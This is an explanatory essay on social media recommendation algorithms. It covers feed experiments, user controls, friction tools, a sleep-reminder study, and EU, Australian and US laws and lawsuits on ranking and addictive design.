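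According to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the new feed contained 6% to 7% less moralised, emotional and partisan content than the engagement-based one, but did not significantly change hostility between the parties. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed enjoyed Bluesky less, while those with the new feed enjoyed it as much as before or more. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of such engagement. A feed that learns from clicks may therefore promote toxic posts because a small minority of users engage with them.

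### Controls that users can adjust

A company could also let people decide how much politics or news they see. Most platforms already offer some controls like this, but apart from following accounts, no more than a few per cent of people use them, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The default setting has a much larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% left it hidden when the company hid it by default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

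In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published a test of YouTube's controls for rejecting recommendations. More than 20,000 volunteers had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. For some of them the button sent YouTube a real signal, such as "Don't recommend channel" or "Not interested", and for others it secretly did nothing. Compared with the dummy button, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

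*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reported more favourable results than Mozilla's study. Its bots watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from their homepages but hardly changed the suggestions beside a video. Mozilla's volunteers had years of varied viewing history, and Mozilla counted any video similar to a rejected one as a failure, which may explain much of the difference. Of the American YouTube users surveyed for the same paper, 44% did not know that the button existed. On TikTok, the equivalent button worked while test accounts kept pressing it, but some topics later came back.

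Newer controls let people describe what they want. In December 2025 Instagram began showing American users the topics it had inferred for their video feed and letting them add or remove some. In 2026 Threads, also owned by Meta, introduced a feature that adjusts a person's feed for three days after they write a request beginning "Dear Algo". An auditor could check whether such requests change the feed by repeating Mozilla's test and secretly discarding some of them. Participants in Cunningham's workshop liked plain-language instructions, but doubted that people who rarely press buttons to adjust their feeds would write whole sentences.

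"Middleware" is third-party software that selects or orders a platform's posts for the user. Bluesky was designed to allow it. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a Bluesky feed that builds on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Users choose where posts come from, such as accounts they follow or posts those accounts have liked. They also move a slider between predicted engagement and "constructiveness", which rewards reasoning, curiosity and respect and penalises scapegoating and outrage.

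More than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026, which is a lot for an independent feed but well under 1% of Bluesky's more than 40 million accounts. Its users presumably already cared about the problem.

Moving MySky's slider changes the formula, but the software may measure something other than what the user means by "constructive". Stray's team had to drop a classifier for nuance from two of its feeds because it mostly detected long comments. On platforms that don't open their feeds to outsiders, middleware has to work through a browser extension, which can't reach the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

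### Pauses, batches and autoplay

A user who wants to stop may benefit more from friction, a small obstacle between an impulse and an action. David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 users of an app called one sec, which makes people wait for a breath before a chosen app opens and then asks whether they still want it. In 36% of cases, they closed the chosen app instead. By the sixth week, they also tried to open it 37% less often than in the first. The users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no comparison group, so the results are better evidence about helping willing users than about imposing pauses on everyone.

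Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received their notifications in batches three times a day reported feeling more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. People who received none gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less when autoplay was off.

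Adding friction, such as a pause, hurts a company's business more directly than using quality ratings does, because a pause works only if some people leave, while a better feed might lead them to stay.

### Sleep reminders that increased late-night use

A platform can also ask people to stop watching. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week-long test of this in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips of under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system ranked these clips higher for a random 10% of users until each user had received one.

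The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. The boost was mild, so only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. Yet late-night use was 14.75% higher across the whole first group, including those who never received a reminder, and total use was 2.2% higher. The increase in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

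Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally gave the algorithm new data on users' tastes. A system that rarely shows someone celebrity videos has little evidence about whether she would like them. The boost showed her one, she watched it, and the system then recommended more entertainment of that sort. They call this "forced exploration". In the following weeks, the first group's feeds contained relatively more games, anime and sport and fewer videos about cars and farming. Time spent on live streams, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same.

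The increase in use is well established because the experiment was large and randomized, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity videos rose only from about 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign. The researchers also expected the algorithm to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

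The study does not show that reminders in general backfire. Its reminder was a clip of a film star, which is itself something to watch. The study did not test a plain message or a screen that locked, and viewers were not asked whether they had meant to go to bed. But if a platform delivers its warnings through the feed, the algorithm will probably treat them like any other video and learn from whoever watches them.

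### Whether users would go elsewhere

A company that makes its app less absorbing may lose attention to its rivals. For example, Maya might spend an hour a day on each of two apps. Turning off autoplay on either one would cut her time there by ten minutes, and she would spend five of those minutes on the other app. If only one company turns it off, that company loses ten minutes and its rival gains five. If both do, each loses ten minutes and gains five back, for a net loss of five. A company might therefore accept a change that applied to its rivals too, but refuse to make it alone.

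The numbers are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. Other apps took up about half of the time that Allcott's participants saved with their limits, and Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube when Guess and colleagues gave them a chronological feed.

Companies' own tests give a fair idea of how viewers would respond to a changed feed, because participants can switch to a rival app at any time. How much use a platform loses depends heavily on the change. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 were seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by half a per cent for a few weeks. Drawing on his Bluesky experiment, Brady told MediaCat that the supposed trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users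 "may be overstated". But he measured how much people enjoyed the platform, and people do not always spend the most time on what they enjoy most.

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand viewers can't detect how the people who make the content would respond if the change applied to everyone. If a platform demoted outrage for all its users, its angriest commentators might move to a rival and take some of their audience with them. Other people might start posting because they no longer had to compete with outrage.

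## Laws on ranking and addictive design

A law can make every company change at once, so that none loses users to a rival that refuses. Most laws on ranking and addictive design are recent, and some are still proposals. There is little direct evidence of how they affect people's feeds, let alone their intentions, so the case for each rests mainly on experiments with similar changes.

### Duties to assess risk

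The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess their services every year for "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children, and consider how their ranking systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so.

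Two other articles deal with ranking directly. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to rank content and explain why some matter more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

Disclosure affects the influence chain only if people respond to it, and people learn even less from a list of criteria than from X's published weights.

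A feed without profiling changes what people see. The experiments on Facebook and X suggest that people who choose one will spend less time on the platform, but that their political attitudes will change little, partly because they may still follow accounts the algorithm introduced them to. They also need to be able to keep the feed they chose. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users do so, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled feed.

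### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission used the risk duties to challenge the design of three large services:

| Date | Service | What the Commission objected to | Changes it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
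| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same four features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos | Rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch |

All three findings are preliminary, and I know of no final decision or fine that has followed.

 

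TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The case against Meta began in May 2024, and PPC Land explains that Meta can defend itself before the Commission decides on any penalty.

The November case goes furthest. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because they argue that harmless-looking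 videos become harmful through repetition.

Officials also told reporters that TikTok's remedies fail. In their tests, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues got less negative results when they tested the same button. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

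TikTok had identified some of the same risks itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, which accepts that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm well-being. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rates the whole category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, so a reader cannot tell how large it thinks the risk from repeated viewing is.

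Isola more sharply criticizes the evidence for the lower rating. TikTok supports the rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. But its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to break up runs of similar videos that the rules allow, so those figures cannot show whether someone still sees five sad videos in a row. TikTok also reports how many people adopted the tools it offers users, but not whether their feeds changed.

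TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with other users would show how much the safeguards reduce repetition. It might also show whether the safeguards improve well-being, which neither the Commission's tests nor the public audits measured.

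The legal argument is also open to challenge. The Digital Services Act mentions behavioural addiction in its introductory recitals, but its articles contain no rule against addictive design. The Commission therefore argues that companies failed to assess and reduce a risk, as Verfassungsblog (2026) explains in the case of TikTok. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and the decision largely strategic and symbolic.

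The Act has already changed one product. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme in its Lite app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, after the Commission opened a case over the scheme's possible addictive effects. TikTok then committed to keeping the scheme out of the EU permanently, but a rewards scheme is much easier to give up than the ranking of the main feed.

### Rules on addictive features

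The European Parliament asked for legislation on addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission responded with two proposals in the autumn of 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes these as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

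The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Services would have to let adults turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The rule would apply to any business that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based.

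Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, and companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like buying something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this clause, which allows consumer law to apply to apps that sell users' attention and charge them nothing. The term is an odd description of habitual scrolling, which may involve no decision, but without the clause people would have less protection when they scroll without thinking.

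The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, promising "more choice and control for consumers". Critics object that choice leaves the work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the off switch for attention-maximising features to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. She notes that the Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

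In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. Her comparison with the rest of the proposal is stronger. The Act would ban ten "dark patterns", including fake notifications and repeated requests to reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The DSA Observatory (2026) had seen the Act as a chance to blacklist some addictive practices too.

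It is also unclear how Article 17 fits with Article 10, which prohibits interfaces likely to manipulate consumers. A company might argue that autoplay cannot be manipulative if users can turn it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to rule out that defence.

By contrast, the think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the proposal, arguing that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The first point fits Gunschera's results on TikTok, but people can have a self-control problem without a clinical disorder.

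The second point is harder to answer because Allcott's experiment did not test features separately. A study described by AK Europa, which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, used 55 questions to look for addictive features and found at least 40 on both Instagram and TikTok. This suggests how common such features are, but it does not show how much each one prolongs use.

An off switch for autoplay or scrolling affects attention, and also the habits that lead people from seeing something to acting on it without forming an intention. The most direct evidence is the Netflix experiment on autoplay. The Commission estimates that the whole Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Much of that benefit would depend on how many people used the switches.

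The KIDS Act would go further for children by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them. This rule, which officials told reporters was directly inspired by the TikTok investigation, would regulate what children are shown. Its effect depends heavily on how "solely" is interpreted. If a platform could comply by adding one lightly weighted survey term to its ranking formula, the order of posts might barely change.

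### Off switches and defaults

The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes draft legislation for a Digital Duty of Care, which the Australian government released in September 2026. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want their default feed to include recommended content or only posts from accounts they follow. Companies would also have to protect under-18s from addictive features in games, apps and chatbots, and check that their safeguards keep working. The draft sets penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

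These rules differ mainly in what happens to an adult who does nothing:

| Rule | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | The platform may keep showing the profiled feed |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed | Addictive features may stay on |
| Australia's feed choice, as drafted | A notification asks the user to choose |
| The Commission's suggestion to Meta | Autoplay and infinite scroll are off |

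In Meta's test of hidden like counts, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to choose to, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Suppose that autoplay adds ten minutes of viewing a day for each of 100,000 people, and that they respond to its settings in the same way. An off switch would cut viewing by 7,200 minutes a day, while turning autoplay off by default would cut it by 350,000, nearly 50 times as much. Not all of the larger cut would be a gain, because some people would have enjoyed autoplay but never looked for the setting.

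A notification avoids part of this problem because nobody has to find a hidden menu. But in one survey, only one in five people said they would switch personalisation off. If that is a fair guide, most feeds would stay as they are. This would not mean the law had failed, since some people prefer recommendations and would then have chosen them. Others might choose the personalised feed even though they want to watch less, just as people often keep up habits they dislike.

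The choice changes what people are shown, but only if they opt out. They still follow the same accounts afterwards, so an Australian who opts out after ten years on a platform may see less change than someone who opts out on the first day.

### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ranking system that learns from data can count as an AI system under the Act. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

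1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm.

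If the system learned to show Daniel the protein powder advertisement when he felt ashamed, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call that manipulation, but the AI Act might not prohibit it. A subscription at $60 a month might not count as significant harm, and shame on a Sunday night is not one of the vulnerabilities the Act lists. The companion apps that pleaded with users not to leave would meet the Act's first condition more easily, but keeping someone for another 80 seconds would probably not meet the fourth.

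The Digital Fairness Act might cover more of these cases, because Article 10 does not require significant harm. The Act's definition of vulnerability also includes circumstances serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that this threshold is too high, since ordinary exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising does not include it.

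The AI Act's ban applies near the end of the influence chain, to effects on intention and action. That makes it hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show what people would otherwise have decided, probably using a company's own randomised tests. These tests could show that a technique changed a group's decisions, even if nobody could tell which members it affected. The ban may also deter companies from trying such techniques, but that effect would be hard to measure.

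### Lawsuits over design

American lawyers have sued under the older law of negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their services, and that this had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

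Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A jury therefore has to separate the harm done by the design from the harm done by the videos, which is hard in practice because infinite scroll holds people's attention only if there is something worth watching.

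The jury had to decide whether negligence probably contributed to one woman's problems, so its verdict does not show how these features affect people on average. The jury also could not observe how she would have fared if she had grown up without the apps. But a small average effect would not show that she was wrong, because people differ greatly in how much they overuse these apps.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to change their products, so it could affect what all their users see and attend to. An award of six million dollars is small for Meta, but hundreds of similar awards would cost billions. Settlements can also require design changes, though Commission officials told reporters that TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into its recommendation system as their own case.

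### Children's feeds and free speech

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this means a feed that selects posts using information about the user. Minors can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. Both laws also restrict notifications at night, and California's also restricts them during school hours. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

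These laws reduce minors' exposure to personalised feeds by making them available only if a family asks. Experiments with chronological feeds suggest that minors would then spend somewhat less time on the apps, but the experiments tested only adults, and teenagers might follow more accounts in response. The restrictions on notifications may have less effect, since people seem to start most of their phone use unprompted, although a notification at 2 a.m. might matter more than most.

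Technology companies argue that such laws violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing and ordering other people's posts is an editorial act, like laying out a newspaper's front page.
2. The First Amendment protects editorial acts.
3. A state therefore needs a strong justification for restricting how a platform ranks posts.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they apply their own standards to decide what appears in a feed. But it left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, regardless of any content standards. Such a feed may express no view, since it can rank videos by how long someone is likely to watch them and not, as a newspaper editor would, by a judgement about what matters.

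Real systems fall between these cases. X's model learned its predictions from users' behaviour, but people at the company chose how to weight them. One could call that choice an editorial judgement about what deserves attention, or an engineering decision about a product.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed rule as a whole, partly because whether an algorithm's output counts as expression depends on how the algorithm works. It did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own suits against the law.

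The argument that ranking is speech also carries a risk for the companies. In 2024 a different federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended videos of a "blackout challenge". It reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect them, because that law covers only what other people say. Other courts disagree. Regulators face a different problem, because a company that ranks content by its own standards of quality instead of predicted clicks, as many reformers want, may have a stronger claim that its ranking is speech.
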